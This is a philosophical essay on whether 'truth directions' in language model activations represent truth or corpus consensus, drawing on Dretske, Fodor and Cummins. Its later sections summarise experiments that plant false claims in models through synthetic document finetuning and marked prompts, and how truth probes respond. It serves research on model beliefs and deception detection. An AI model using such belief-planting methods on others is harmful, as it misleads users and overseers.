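The differences between Dretske's child and a language model in its original training on text are easiest to see side by side.

| | Child learning "bird" | Model learning from text |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Clear cases of birds and other things | True claims mixed with popular falsehoods from the start |
| Who sorts the examples | A teacher who knows what birds are | Nobody |
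| Measure of success | Saying "bird" only when there is one | Predicting the next token |
| Response to the confusing case | The teacher says that a plane isn't a bird | The update makes the popular falsehood more likely |
| End of learning | When the child can identify birds | When the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stop changing |

Fodor imagined a fox appearing during training. A language model's training includes actual cases of this kind, because falsehoods that many texts repeat appear many times in the training data. If the direction was active on those falsehoods while the model was learning, it never indicated truth, so it has no earlier content to keep.

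Fodor considered a reply on Dretske's behalf, that the teacher would have corrected the mistake. This reply also fails for language model training. Suppose that a text says "A goldfish forgets everything within seconds". The higher the probability the model assigned to "seconds", the lower its loss, and the update raises that probability further. Other texts may push the model towards "months", but only because they contain that word, not because the claim is true.

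Stich describes a similar case, in which birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul. Viceroys look the same but don't store the same foul-tasting substance. If a bird learns among monarchs only, the state that makes it avoid them indicates monarchs, but if it learns where both species are common, the state can only indicate "monarch or viceroy". A language model is like the second bird, because it learns where both truths and popular falsehoods are common.

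Only monarchs taste foul, and Buster's furms sting while murms don't. This gives us some reason to think that the avoidance is about monarchs or furms, even if Cummins is right that Dretske's theory can't use it. We have no similar reason to think that a truth direction is about truth when the training text includes popular falsehoods, because predicting "seconds" in a text that says "seconds" reduces the loss just as predicting "Paris" does in a text that says "Paris".

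Someone who holds that the direction means "true" could reply that popular falsehoods are rare compared with popular truths. The University of Houston notes discuss a similar suggestion, that a state means "mouse" because shrews cause it only occasionally. In Stich's butterfly example, viceroys are common at one end of a region and become gradually rarer until there are none at the other end. He sees no principled way to say where the state stops meaning "monarch or viceroy" and starts meaning "monarch". We would have the same trouble saying how few popular falsehoods a corpus must contain for the direction to mean "true".

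The 1988 theory offers a better argument that the direction represents truth. On that theory, what a state represents depends on why it came to control behaviour. Texts agree that Paris is in France partly because it is. Facts explain much of the regularity that training exploits, so perhaps they are part of the explanation of why the direction exists. But the same reasoning would imply that the rat's state represents a switch in Stich's version of the experiment, where closing the switch both turns on the light and connects the bar to the food. The switch explains why light and food go together, yet it would be odd to conclude that the rat's state represents it. To represent truth instead of the texts' agreement, the direction would need some further connection with truth.

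In the artificial language, the truth direction controls how confidently the model predicts the next attribute, so it fits the 1988 theory quite well. It acquired this role because when one attribute matches the usual one, the next is more likely to match too. On this theory, its function would be to indicate that the claim just read is the usual one, or perhaps that the next one will be. Neither of these contents is that the claim is true, and choosing between them is like choosing between the light and the food.

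Children never stop learning, whereas a model's weights stop changing when its developers finish training it. This is a more definite end than any Fodor could find for a child, but the advantage is limited. Developers usually follow the original training with post-training, and many models go through several rounds of it. Even with fixed weights, a model's responses change with what it has just read, as Llama's did when it read two false sentences before a fact.

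A definite end to training would not answer the objection about the fox anyway. We can carry out Fodor's thought experiment on a model by showing the same falsehood to the finished model and to a copy saved just before the last update. A single update changes the weights very little, so the two should respond almost identically. Nothing at the end of training could turn a correct response into an error.

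### Three possible learning periods

Dretske's theory might still apply if we chose a different part of the model's history as the learning period, such as early training, post-training or the fitting of the probe.

Counting only the early phase as the learning period would not keep popular falsehoods from affecting the direction's content, because developers normally shuffle the training texts, so the early ones contain as many popular falsehoods as the later ones. In the artificial language there was no truth direction during the early phase, and in Pythia no sudden change marked the end of that phase. Wherever we ended the learning period, the most plausible content would be "corpus consensus". This content would belong to the model, since it comes from the model's own training. It would allow some errors, such as later firing on a claim that most texts deny, but firing on a popular falsehood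 that most texts repeat would always count as correct.

A developer could make the early phase of training cleaner by leaving out text with popular falsehoods until later. The direction might then come to represent truth, or at least what the people who checked the text thought was true. But later training would keep changing the direction, and we would need a reason to think its content stayed the same. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* argues that theories that base content on a creature's past generally have trouble giving a state a definite content while also allowing it to misrepresent. If we include the popular falsehoods, a truth direction has a definite content, but representing them as true isn't an error. It can be an error if we exclude them, but only because we have decided in advance which examples count.

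Post-training for truthfulness resembles teaching more closely than pretraining does. People, or other models, compare a model's answers and reward the accurate ones, and the resulting updates change the model's weights, so any content a direction acquired this way would belong to the model. But that content would be "what the raters accept as true", because a rater who believes that goldfish forget everything within seconds will reward that falsehood. If the raters look everything up, the content becomes "what a reliable source would say".

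Fodor's objection about the teacher's intentions has less force for a language model than for a child. He was trying to explain how minds can have content at all, whereas a language model is an artefact, and an artefact such as a voltmeter can get its function from the people who made it. But raters judge whole answers and never see how the direction responds when the model reads a statement, so their intentions apply to the model's answers and only indirectly, if at all, to the direction.

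Post-training also can't explain the truth directions that researchers have found in models without it, such as Pythia. At most, it could give an existing direction new content. If such a change explains why Ying and colleagues' probes handled flattering answers worse in the chat models, the new content may be even further from truth.

Fitting the probe matches Dretske's 1981 description best. Researchers present true and false statements with correct labels, the fitting procedure adjusts the direction when it misclassifies one, and the process has a definite end. This also answers Fodor's fox objection, because researchers would have labelled the goldfish sentence false if they had included it in the training set. The procedure would then have turned the direction away from it as far as the other examples allowed. If fitting the probe is the learning period, the direction's natural content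 is "true", and firing on a popular falsehood is a mistake.

However, the labels alone don't give the probe this content, because on the usual training statements they fit "widely believed" just as well as "true". "True" is the better description because the researchers would have labelled a popular falsehood as false, so the probe's content again depends on the teacher's intentions.

The content also belongs to the researchers' probe and not to the model, because fitting a probe doesn't change the model's weights, and so the model's activations for the goldfish sentence are the same before and after. The labels can determine which of several similar directions a probe picks out, as Dies and colleagues found, but the model's own training must first have separated the statements in a way the probe can use.

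The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which the height of a column of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, so people can use it as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. If someone marks the glass in degrees and the pressure changes, the thermometer gives a wrong temperature, but the mercury itself doesn't misrepresent anything. A probe's labels are like the marks on the glass. When the probe classifies the goldfish sentence as true, the probe is wrong, but the model is wrong only if the activation already meant "true" before anyone fitted a probe to it.

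## Fodor's asymmetric dependence applied to a truth direction

Fodor proposed his answer to the disjunction problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in the title essay of *A Theory of Content* (1990). On this theory, a state's content comes from how its present causes depend on one another, not from how the state arose. The theory therefore needs no learning period, and a truth direction could represent truth even if popular falsehoods appeared throughout the model's training.

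### The conditions

People often think about dogs when no dog is in view. A question such as "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can cause such a thought, and so can another thought. The thought is still about dogs whatever causes it, and Fodor calls this the robustness of meaning. He therefore stopped looking for special circumstances in which only dogs cause the thought, and instead looked for the one cause on which all the others depend.

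In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state X means "dog" if it meets three conditions.

1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. If anything other than a dog actually causes X, it does so only because dogs do, and the reverse is not the case.
3. The dependence holds at a time. If the connection between dogs and X broke, the other connections would break at that same moment.

Rønning's *Naturalizing Meaning* (2008) discusses a condition that Fodor added in 1990, which requires that dogs have caused some actual occurrences of X. The laws in Fodor's theory hold only other things being equal. Fodor offers the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a state that fails them might get its content in some other way.

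Foxes cause X only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing X, foxes would stop too, but if a person learned to tell the two apart, dogs would still cause X. Because the dependence is one-way, X means "dog", and an X caused by a fox is an error. X does not mean "dog or fox", because the law that dogs or foxes cause X holds only as long as dogs cause it.

The third condition excludes dependence that lies in the past. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Similarly, someone might learn to recognise dogs by looking only at foxes, but we would not want that to make their state mean "fox".

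### Three laws and how they could be related

Suppose that a truth direction obeys three laws, other things being equal:

- True statements make it fire (the truth law).
- Popular falsehoods make it fire (the falsehood law).
- Statements that match the corpus consensus make it fire (the corpus law).

Probing studies haven't established the falsehood law for any direction, but the disjunction problem arises only if something like that law holds. To apply Fodor's theory, we compare the laws in pairs and ask whether one would hold without the other. Comparing the truth law with the falsehood law has three plausible results.

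| If truths stopped making it fire, would popular falsehoods stop too? | If popular falsehoods stopped making it fire, would truths stop too? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | no | true or widely believed |
| yes | yes | neither law is basic, and both may depend on a third |

The middle row reflects Fodor's treatment of states whose content really is disjunctive. As Robert Cummins explains in *Covariance II*, the causes of such a state have equal status, and neither one's link to the state depends on the other's.

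The answer in the second column is probably "no" for most popular falsehoods, because a model that learned the facts about goldfish would presumably treat "Paris is in France" as before. The answer in the first column is disputed.

### Falsehoods that pass for truths

Suppose the direction responds to signs that a claim is true, such as its agreement with other claims the model has learned or its appearance in careful texts. Popular falsehoods often show the same signs, because the people who believe them write about them confidently. The goldfish sentence is then like the fox. If the direction stopped responding to these signs, neither truths nor popular falsehoods would activate it. If the model learned to recognise the falsehoods, truths would still activate the direction but the falsehoods would not. This is the top row of the table, so the direction means "true".

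Cummins found a flaw in this kind of reasoning, using a person who mistakes shrews for mice. Mice and shrews both produce a mousy look, which produces the state. There are two places to break the connection:

- If the mousy look no longer produces the state, neither animal does.
- If one animal no longer has the mousy look, the other still produces the state.

A fair comparison breaks the same link for both animals, and breaking either link this way gives no asymmetry. To conclude that the state means "mouse", we have to break the second link when we imagine that mice no longer cause the state, and the first link when we imagine that shrews no longer do. The same applies to a truth direction, with the signs of truth in place of the mousy look. If the direction stops responding to the signs, we get the bottom row of the table, and if one group of statements loses the signs, we get the middle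 row. We get the top row only by mixing the two kinds of break. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against mixing them, but he doubts that such a tailored comparison could explain why a state means what it does.

Someone could defend the mixture by comparing the smallest change that would break each law, since Fodor often explained dependence by how far possible worlds are from ours. Popular falsehoods are relatively few, so the smallest change that breaks their law may be to correct the model on each of them. Truths are vastly more numerous, so the smallest change that breaks their law may be to cut the direction off from the signs of truth, which would break the law for falsehoods too. We could try to measure the size of these changes in a model, for instance by how much the weights must change. But Rønning notes that philosophers don't agree on how to measure the distance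 between possible worlds, and nobody has shown that a change in weights is the right measure. The defence would also fail for a corpus in which popular falsehoods were as common as truths.

Fodor sometimes settled such cases by asking what a creature could ever tell apart. A frog snaps at any small black dot because its visual system can't distinguish flies from other dots, so he concluded that the frog detects black dots, not flies. Macbeth mistook the appearance of a dagger for a dagger, but he was the kind of creature that could tell them apart, so his mental state meant "dagger" and would have meant it even if he had never noticed a mistake.

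A language model is like the frog if we hold its weights fixed, because the goldfish sentence on its own always produces the same activation, and like Macbeth if we allow further training, which could correct the error. The fairest comparison probably keeps the weights fixed but lets the model read something first, such as a report of an experiment on goldfish memory. If the direction then stops firing on the myth but still fires on truths, the model can tell them apart with the abilities it already has, which supports taking the direction's content to be "true".

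### Whether the corpus is like smoke or like a retina

Fodor's own example of smoke and fire suggests a different content. When someone sees smoke from a fire and thinks "smoke", the thought also carries information about the fire. Fodor explains that the thought means "smoke" and not "fire" because its connection with fire depends on its connection with smoke. If fires stopped producing smoke, smoke would still produce the thought, but if smoke stopped producing the thought, fires would no longer produce it either.

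Facts influence what people write, and those texts shape what makes the direction fire. If writers had put most European cities in the wrong countries, the direction would presumably fire on statements that give the wrong locations. If the direction stopped responding to what the texts assert, it would also stop firing on statements that give the true locations. So truths and popular falsehoods would both make it fire only because the corpus asserts them. The direction would mean "corpus consensus", and it would be correct to fire on a falsehood that most texts repeat.

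But this argument seems to prove too much, because a horse causes thoughts about horses only by way of an image on the retina. If horses changed their appearance, the old image would still produce the thought, but if the image stopped producing it, horses that looked like that would stop too. By the reasoning about smoke, the thought should mean "horse image", which is the distality problem again. In practice, a horse can produce many different images, sounds and smells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this threatens to leave the thought with no content at all, since none of their connections to the thought supports all the others.

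Fodor replied that almost anything, such as a hoofprint or a farmer's remark, can be evidence of a horse, depending on what else a person believes. The list of possible sensory causes is therefore open-ended, and he held that such a list can't figure in a law. The items on it share a connection with horses, so the relevant law is the one about horses.

This reply works well against the idea that a truth direction represents particular strings of text, because a claim about goldfish can occur in any language and any wording. It works less well against "corpus consensus", which is a single property, like being smoke, rather than a list. Whether the corpus is more like smoke or a retina therefore depends on whether the direction's responses follow what most texts assert. Poulis and colleagues' results with equations suggest that they don't always. Someone who favours the corpus could widen the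 content to "follows from what the texts assert", which covers the equations and differs from "true" only where the texts are wrong or incomplete.

Fodor also argued that when A causes B and B causes C, C doesn't mean B if C never occurs without B, because a state has content only if something other than its proper cause can produce it. This rules out the nearest causes in a language model, such as the pattern at layer 14 that precedes every firing at layer 15, as what a truth direction represents. But it doesn't rule out "corpus consensus", since a direction can fire on claims that no text makes, such as statements about invented cities.

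### Claims the model can't tell apart

People once couldn't tell jadeite from nephrite and called both minerals "jade". If jadeite stopped causing a person's thought of jade, nephrite would stop too, and vice versa. This dependence is symmetric, so on Fodor's conditions the thought means neither mineral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it can't mean "jade" either, because the law connecting jade to the thought would break if the law for either mineral did.

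A model trained only on text from before 1956 would be in this position with the old chromosome count. The model could not use its training text to distinguish the error from the surrounding truths, so we could not stop the direction from firing on errors like this without also stopping it from firing on truths like those.

Fodor accepted that his kind of theory can distinguish two contents only if the thinker could respond to them differently. He added the condition about actual causes partly to deal with a thought experiment about a distant planet where a liquid called XYZ looks and tastes like water. XYZ has never caused anyone on Earth to think of water, so our thought doesn't cover it. This condition doesn't help with popular falsehoods, because they occur in the corpus and, by assumption, actually make the direction fire.

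Rønning discusses a harder case from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, in which our water contains traces of a third substance, ABC. People could distinguish ABC from water only in conditions that would kill them, such as the gravity inside a black hole. ABC has then caused some actual thoughts about water, so Fodor's conditions include it in the content of those thoughts, although it seems clear that "water" means only water. A text-only model is in much the same position with an error that no text has exposed.

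Fodor's treatment of a case from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker suggests another description of such a model. A woman who learned the word "cat" from robots that look exactly like cats sees a real cat and calls it a cat. Fodor accepted that her word is true of both cats and robots, but denied that it means "cat or robot", because she doesn't have those two concepts to combine. Her mistake was to assume that everything she called a cat shared a single property. Similarly, a direction might apply correctly to both truths and undetectable errors without meaning "true or widely believed". The model's mistake would be treating the two as one kind, rather than activating the direction on any particular sentence.

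### Editing activations

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that an electrode in the right place might produce X in someone's brain whether or not dogs could still produce it. The connection between electrodes and X then wouldn't depend on the one between dogs and X, so the second condition would fail. If we could produce every brain state this way, the conditions would almost never be met.

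Researchers can do the same thing to a language model far more precisely, by adding a truth direction to the activations at a chosen layer. They can activate the direction this way while the model reads "Paris is in Japan", and they could still do so if truths no longer had any effect on the direction. A defender of Fodor could point out that the second condition covers only things that *actually* cause the state, and nobody has edited most copies of a model. But the direction would then lose its content in any edited copy, even if it responded to every sentence as before whenever the activations were left alone.

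It seems better to treat editing as interference, just as a law about how trees grow doesn't cover what happens when someone cuts one down. Excluding edits also protects Fodor's reply about causal chains. Editing layer 15 makes the direction fire without the usual pattern at layer 14, so if edits counted, that pattern would again be a candidate for what the direction represents.

### Whether dependence presupposes meaning

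Fodor wanted to explain meaning without assuming it. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ask why foxes should produce a chemical event in the brain only because dogs do. Answering that the event means "dog" and people confuse foxes with dogs uses the meaning to explain the dependence. The claim that popular falsehoods "pass for truths" has the same problem if it only means that the model takes them to be true.

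Cummins makes a related objection with the story of Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and Broomhilda has never seen a mouse. She responds to shrews only because the tribe wants mice, and she can respond to mice only because she practised on shrews. The dependence goes both ways, yet Cummins thinks her state plainly means "mouse". Post-training for truthfulness can have a similar structure. Raters want true answers but can reward only answers that match their reference works, so a model's response to truth and its response to reference works might each depend on the other.

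Fodor replied to cases like Broomhilda's that only present dependence counts, however a person learned the word. Cummins considers this ad hoc. Fodor answered the general charge of circularity by saying that a theory needs only to state its conditions without using words such as "means" or "believes". The connection between protons and thoughts about protons involves a great deal of inference, but he thought it was enough that the connection exists and can be described without such words. He also thought we could know that a law connects two properties without knowing which counterfactuals follow from it.

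With a language model, we can sometimes describe the mechanism, such as the cancelling attributes in the one-layer transformer trained on an artificial language. This description doesn't mention meaning, so it avoids the circle, but it favours "corpus consensus" because memorised falsehoods cancel as well. An explanation in which falsehoods depend on truths would need a different mechanism, and the researchers did not find one in the larger models they examined.

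### Which counterfactuals researchers can test

The falsehood law is the easiest to break. Researchers can train a model on corrections to a set of misconceptions and check that the direction no longer fires on those misconceptions. If it still fires on truths, the answer in the second column of the table is "no". Giving the model the corrections in a prompt would test the same thing without changing its weights.

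Nobody can break the truth law by changing the facts, but facts sometimes change by themselves. Suppose a minister resigns a month after a model's training ends. The sentence "She is the minister" is now false, but it produces the same activation as before, because the weights and the words are the same. The firing therefore doesn't depend on the present fact. The direction could still represent truth, since a person who hasn't heard the news would also go on believing the sentence.

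Researchers can partly separate truth from what the corpus says by planting a false claim: they train a finished model further on generated texts that all assume the claim. If the direction then fires on the claim, it has tracked the texts rather than the facts. But a law connects kinds of things, so planting one claim leaves the law connecting truth to firing otherwise intact. To break that law, researchers would have to falsify so much of the corpus that truth no longer predicted firing at all.

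Fodor's requirement that the dependence hold at a time causes more trouble. Suppose researchers train a new model on a corpus with few ordinary truths, and popular falsehoods never activate any direction. Ordinary truths may have been necessary for the original direction to form, as food was necessary for the bell to make Pavlov's dog salivate. Fodor doesn't count that kind of dependence. He requires that if truths stopped activating the existing direction, popular falsehoods would stop activating it at the same moment.

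Further training of a finished model comes closer, but it still takes many updates, each of which can change other parts of the model. If truths and popular falsehoods both stop activating the direction, one may have depended on the other, or the training may have damaged both connections separately. If only the truths stop, the falsehoods may have been independent of them, or the training may have created a new route for the falsehoods. The direction may also have moved, so that a probe fitted afterward finds a different one.

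An intervention during a single run avoids the delay. Researchers could disable part of the network while the model processes a truth and again while it processes a popular falsehood, leaving the weights otherwise unchanged, and compare the results. They would need to know what the disabled part does to interpret the comparison. If it carries the signs of truth that both kinds of statement share, neither kind will make the direction fire, and Cummins's objection applies. If it stores what the model has learned about goldfish, only statements about goldfish will be affected, and the result will be little evidence about the law for truths in general.

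## Experiments that plant false claims in training text

Researchers plant a false claim in a trained model through synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that all assume the claim. The documents don't change the facts, and they don't change public opinion, since hardly anyone outside the laboratory reads them. The training therefore separates what texts assert from what is true and from what people believe, although it takes too many updates to meet Fodor's conditions.

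### Twenty-four planted claims

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They sorted the claims into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Relation to what the model has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | 5 | The training text ends before the supposed event, so nothing in it contradicts the claim | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 |
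| Before cutoff | 5 | Conceivable, but some training text contradicts it | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Sounds plausible, but conflicts with technical knowledge | Roman concrete heals its cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Conflicts with basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The claims in the after-cutoff grade are the least reliably false, since at least one, about attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes a real event.

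For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write a background story in which the claim was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. The model then generated 40,000 documents that agreed with the story, each about 500 tokens long, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture. For comparison, they tried a convincing prompt that asserted the claim, and a technique that directly edits the weights storing a particular fact.

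Editing the weights worked poorly, but with either of the other methods, the model used most of the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and its tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The documents were all in English, but the trained models' answers fitted the planted claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so the training did more than make particular strings of words familiar.

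Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. The trained models mostly kept to the planted claim, while the prompted models often gave it up.

### What happened to the truth direction

Slocum and colleagues fitted an ordinary truth probe at layer 35, using 200 true and false statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. The probe also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. They then wrote questions with two answers, one matching the planted claim and one matching the facts, and ran the probe on each answer. They counted a claim as implanted in the activations only to the extent that the probe scored the false answer as true and the correct answer as false.

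After the training, for most of the planted claims, the direction fired on the falsehood and stopped firing on the corresponding truth. The most egregious claims were the exception. The facts had not changed, so the direction's firing must depend on the training text.

The flipped probe shows only that facts and opinions affect the direction through text. It doesn't show that the direction's content is "corpus consensus". Someone who reads a forged newspaper may come to believe that Kansas voted to remove abortion rights, but that belief is about Kansas, not newspapers. Likewise, if the direction represents truth, the documents have misled the model. If it represents "widely believed", they could have misled the model about what bakers think, because they present baking cakes at 450°F as standard professional practice. To choose between these contents, we have to know which texts change the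 direction.

It is also unclear how much the flip depends on learning. The same probe flipped for most claims when they appeared only in the prompt, with the weights and training corpus unchanged. This should not have happened if the direction represented only the corpus consensus. The prompted models often abandoned the claims when asked to think again, so we should not conclude that they had come to accept them. When the prompt also urged the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's score for the false claims fell further in prompted models than in trained ones. The direction seems to respond partly to what is assumed in the current conversation, as it did in the models that played historical characters.

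An experiment with search results, similar to the suggested test with a report on goldfish memory, supports the same conclusion. Slocum and colleagues gave their trained models a simulated web search that returned the true account, and the models' answers moved substantially towards the truth. But when the search returned the false account to the original model, it accepted that account about as often as the trained models had accepted the true one. The models tended to follow the account they had just read, so the trained models' switch to the true one is weak evidence that they can recognise truth.

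### Claims that repetition does not carry

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to plant each claim, but planting worked much better for some claims than for others. Success depended heavily on the claim's prior plausibility, which they measured as the probability that the model gave the false answer before it was trained on the documents. This probability explained around 60% of the variation on most of their tests.

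Most claims took hold with somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped only the egregious ones. These also depended more on variety among the documents. When Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents to keep the number of training steps the same, the more plausible claims took hold as well as before. But for an invented programming convention called the "ignore below" comment, the share of answers consistent with the claim fell from 80% to 50%.

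Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one background story taught a model to repeat a false claim about as well as training on varied documents did. But the model trained on paraphrases was much less likely to use the claim when it reasoned about related subjects.

These results count against the view that the direction represents "most training texts assert this". On that view, the number of assertions should matter, but not their fit with other knowledge. However, the egregious claims could have failed because the old texts still outnumbered the new ones. Forty thousand documents may outnumber everything the model had read about a vote in Kansas, but they are few compared with everything people have written about gravity.

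The reply works less well for some egregious claims, such as that lightning forms perfect triangles and hexagons or that angry honeybees can break the sound barrier. Few writers have denied either, so a simple count would favour the planted documents. The obstacle to planting these claims is that they conflict with what the model has learned about lightning and insects. Slocum and colleagues report probe results by grade, and this grade also includes inverse cube gravity, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the view that the direction responds to how well a claim agrees with the rest of what the model has learned. That is compatible with the direction representing truth, since people also spot forgeries by checking them against other knowledge, and with it representing "follows from what the texts assert".

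Some documents changed the models' answers even though they were labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each one explaining that it was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognised from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but the notice weakened the model's acceptance of only the egregious claims. After training on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true, the model no longer accepted the claim once the instruction was removed. A model can therefore repeat a claim throughout its training without coming to treat it as true.

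### A stricter probe

The ordinary probe doesn't show whether the model's activations still differ between the planted claims and real knowledge. To find out, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They labelled the planted falsehoods as false, fitted a probe on 59 of the topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They included the true claims so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting synthetic documents.

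This probe identified most of the planted falsehoods. It missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones, and could find no direction that reliably separated these from ordinary truths. When Slocum and colleagues left out the planted true claims, the probe caught more of the before-cutoff claims, presumably because it could then detect them by traces of the synthetic documents.

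It isn't clear that the stricter probe found the real truth direction while the ordinary one found something shallower. The researchers analysed the stricter direction with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They examined the 20 features that contributed most to the direction.

Some of these features were what we would expect in a truth probe. The direction pointed away from a feature that responds to false statements about geography and history, and from one that responds to conspiracy theories, including the claim that nobody ever built a nuclear bomb. The conspiracy feature suggests that a model can mark a popular falsehood as both widely discussed and untrue.

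Other features of the direction had less to do with truth. It pointed away from hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the Moon, and towards "normalness", meaning things that are statistically typical or choices that are cautious and traditional. The generated documents also used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, probably because the model writing them presented the false claims as remarkable discoveries. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on these words. If so, the probe separates planted falsehoods from real knowledge partly because the documents described the falsehoods as surprising, and the separation does not prove that the model disbelieves them.

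The stricter probe has the same weakness as the probes fitted on Paris and Japan. The researchers controlled for synthetic origin, but the false planted claims may still have sounded more surprising than the true ones.

### Claims taken from the prompt

Planting a claim normally requires a separate training run. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as existing knowledge. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put the relevant claim in front of each document during training. Then they gave the model claims it had not been trained on.

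The belief rate is the share of answers that acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. For example, a model told that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. For simple questions about unfamiliar claims, the rate was 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation partway through the network into the words it would make the model more likely to write. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count just after the model read a claim in the marked part of the prompt.

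| Model | Claim | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept marked claims | New false claim | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept marked claims | True | 0.010 |

The last two rows show that the model no longer flagged a marked falsehood, even though no training document had asserted it and the original corpus contradicted many such claims. A model can therefore stop registering a claim as false without seeing it repeated. This probably happened because every training document was written as if the claim before it were true. A model can predict such documents better if it treats the marked claim as true for the rest of the text, much as the small transformer trained on an artificial language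 used its truth direction to predict the next attribute. The changed activations may therefore represent something closer to "this text will treat the claim as true" than to "this claim is true".

The lens doesn't measure a truth direction, and its readout is hard to interpret because training also made the models less sensitive to false statements outside the marked part of the prompt. On Marks and Tegmark's false statements, the count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained versions. A low count may therefore be partly due to the model losing some of its ability to flag falsehoods.

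The trained model was also no more likely to defend claims with low counts than those with high counts. After a user had twice insisted that a claim was wrong, it still maintained the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. It gave up claims with higher counts more often only after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for using a claim without citing the prompt. A drawback of that stage is that it trained the model directly on the behaviour that the belief rate measures.

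After training on 1,000 or more marked claims, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave answers that followed the claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. The model mostly seems to have followed what it was told.

### The effects of late training

These experiments all alter a model that has already learned the truth about most of the subjects. A false claim taught intensively at the end of training may leave a different kind of trace from a popular falsehood that was in the training text from the start. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested models with planted claims about cakes, Kansas and Roman concrete, among other subjects, and found their activations biased towards the planted information. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened the bias, but also affected how far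 the models accepted the claims. Slocum and colleagues found the same kind of bias even when their models processed unrelated web pages.

The ordinary probe flipped, scoring 450°F as true and 350°F as false. A general focus on cakes can't explain this, because it would have raised the scores of both answers. A specific association with the figure 450 would be harder to rule out.

Sutradhar and Roger found that further training on a false claim also made models more likely to rate other invented things as real. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. In 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false claim, the average rose to 0.343. Probe scores from before and after the training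 therefore come from models that differ in much more than one belief.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that researchers have to check planted beliefs with the same methods they use for any other belief, and that a model may still be playing a role. If we don't know what a truth direction represents, we can't rely on it to confirm that a belief was planted.

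### When training texts disagree

An ordinary corpus contains both texts that repeat a popular falsehood and texts that correct it. Slocum and colleagues cite two earlier findings about how models resolve such conflicts. Kang and Choi (2023) pointed to how often each claim appears, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) to a preference for documents that look trustworthy.

The new experiments give some evidence against the second idea, that a model learns "what a reliable source would say" from text. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to name real institutions, invented ones or none, and this made no difference to how well the claims took hold. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some results, but it also made the documents more generic. The evidence is limited because the experiments measured the model's answers instead of its truth direction. The documents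 also all agreed with one another, so the experiments didn't test what the model does when a careful source and a careless one conflict.

Models do weigh sources when the prompt contains conflicting information. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources and found that they preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media. But repeating the information from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference.

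Training a model from scratch is a cleaner test of frequency, and it also avoids the problems of late training. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so correct and wrong solutions were equally common. The errors were random for some models and followed a single false rule for others.

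It isn't enough to ask whether a model finds the correct answer more probable than a given wrong one. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong answers 0.05 would always pass, although it thinks an error is as likely as not. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong answer the error generator could produce:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

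A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the correct answers a share of 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave them 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answers had no advantage at any model size, up to about 3 billion parameters. The exception was a differently built rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct answer kept about 56%.

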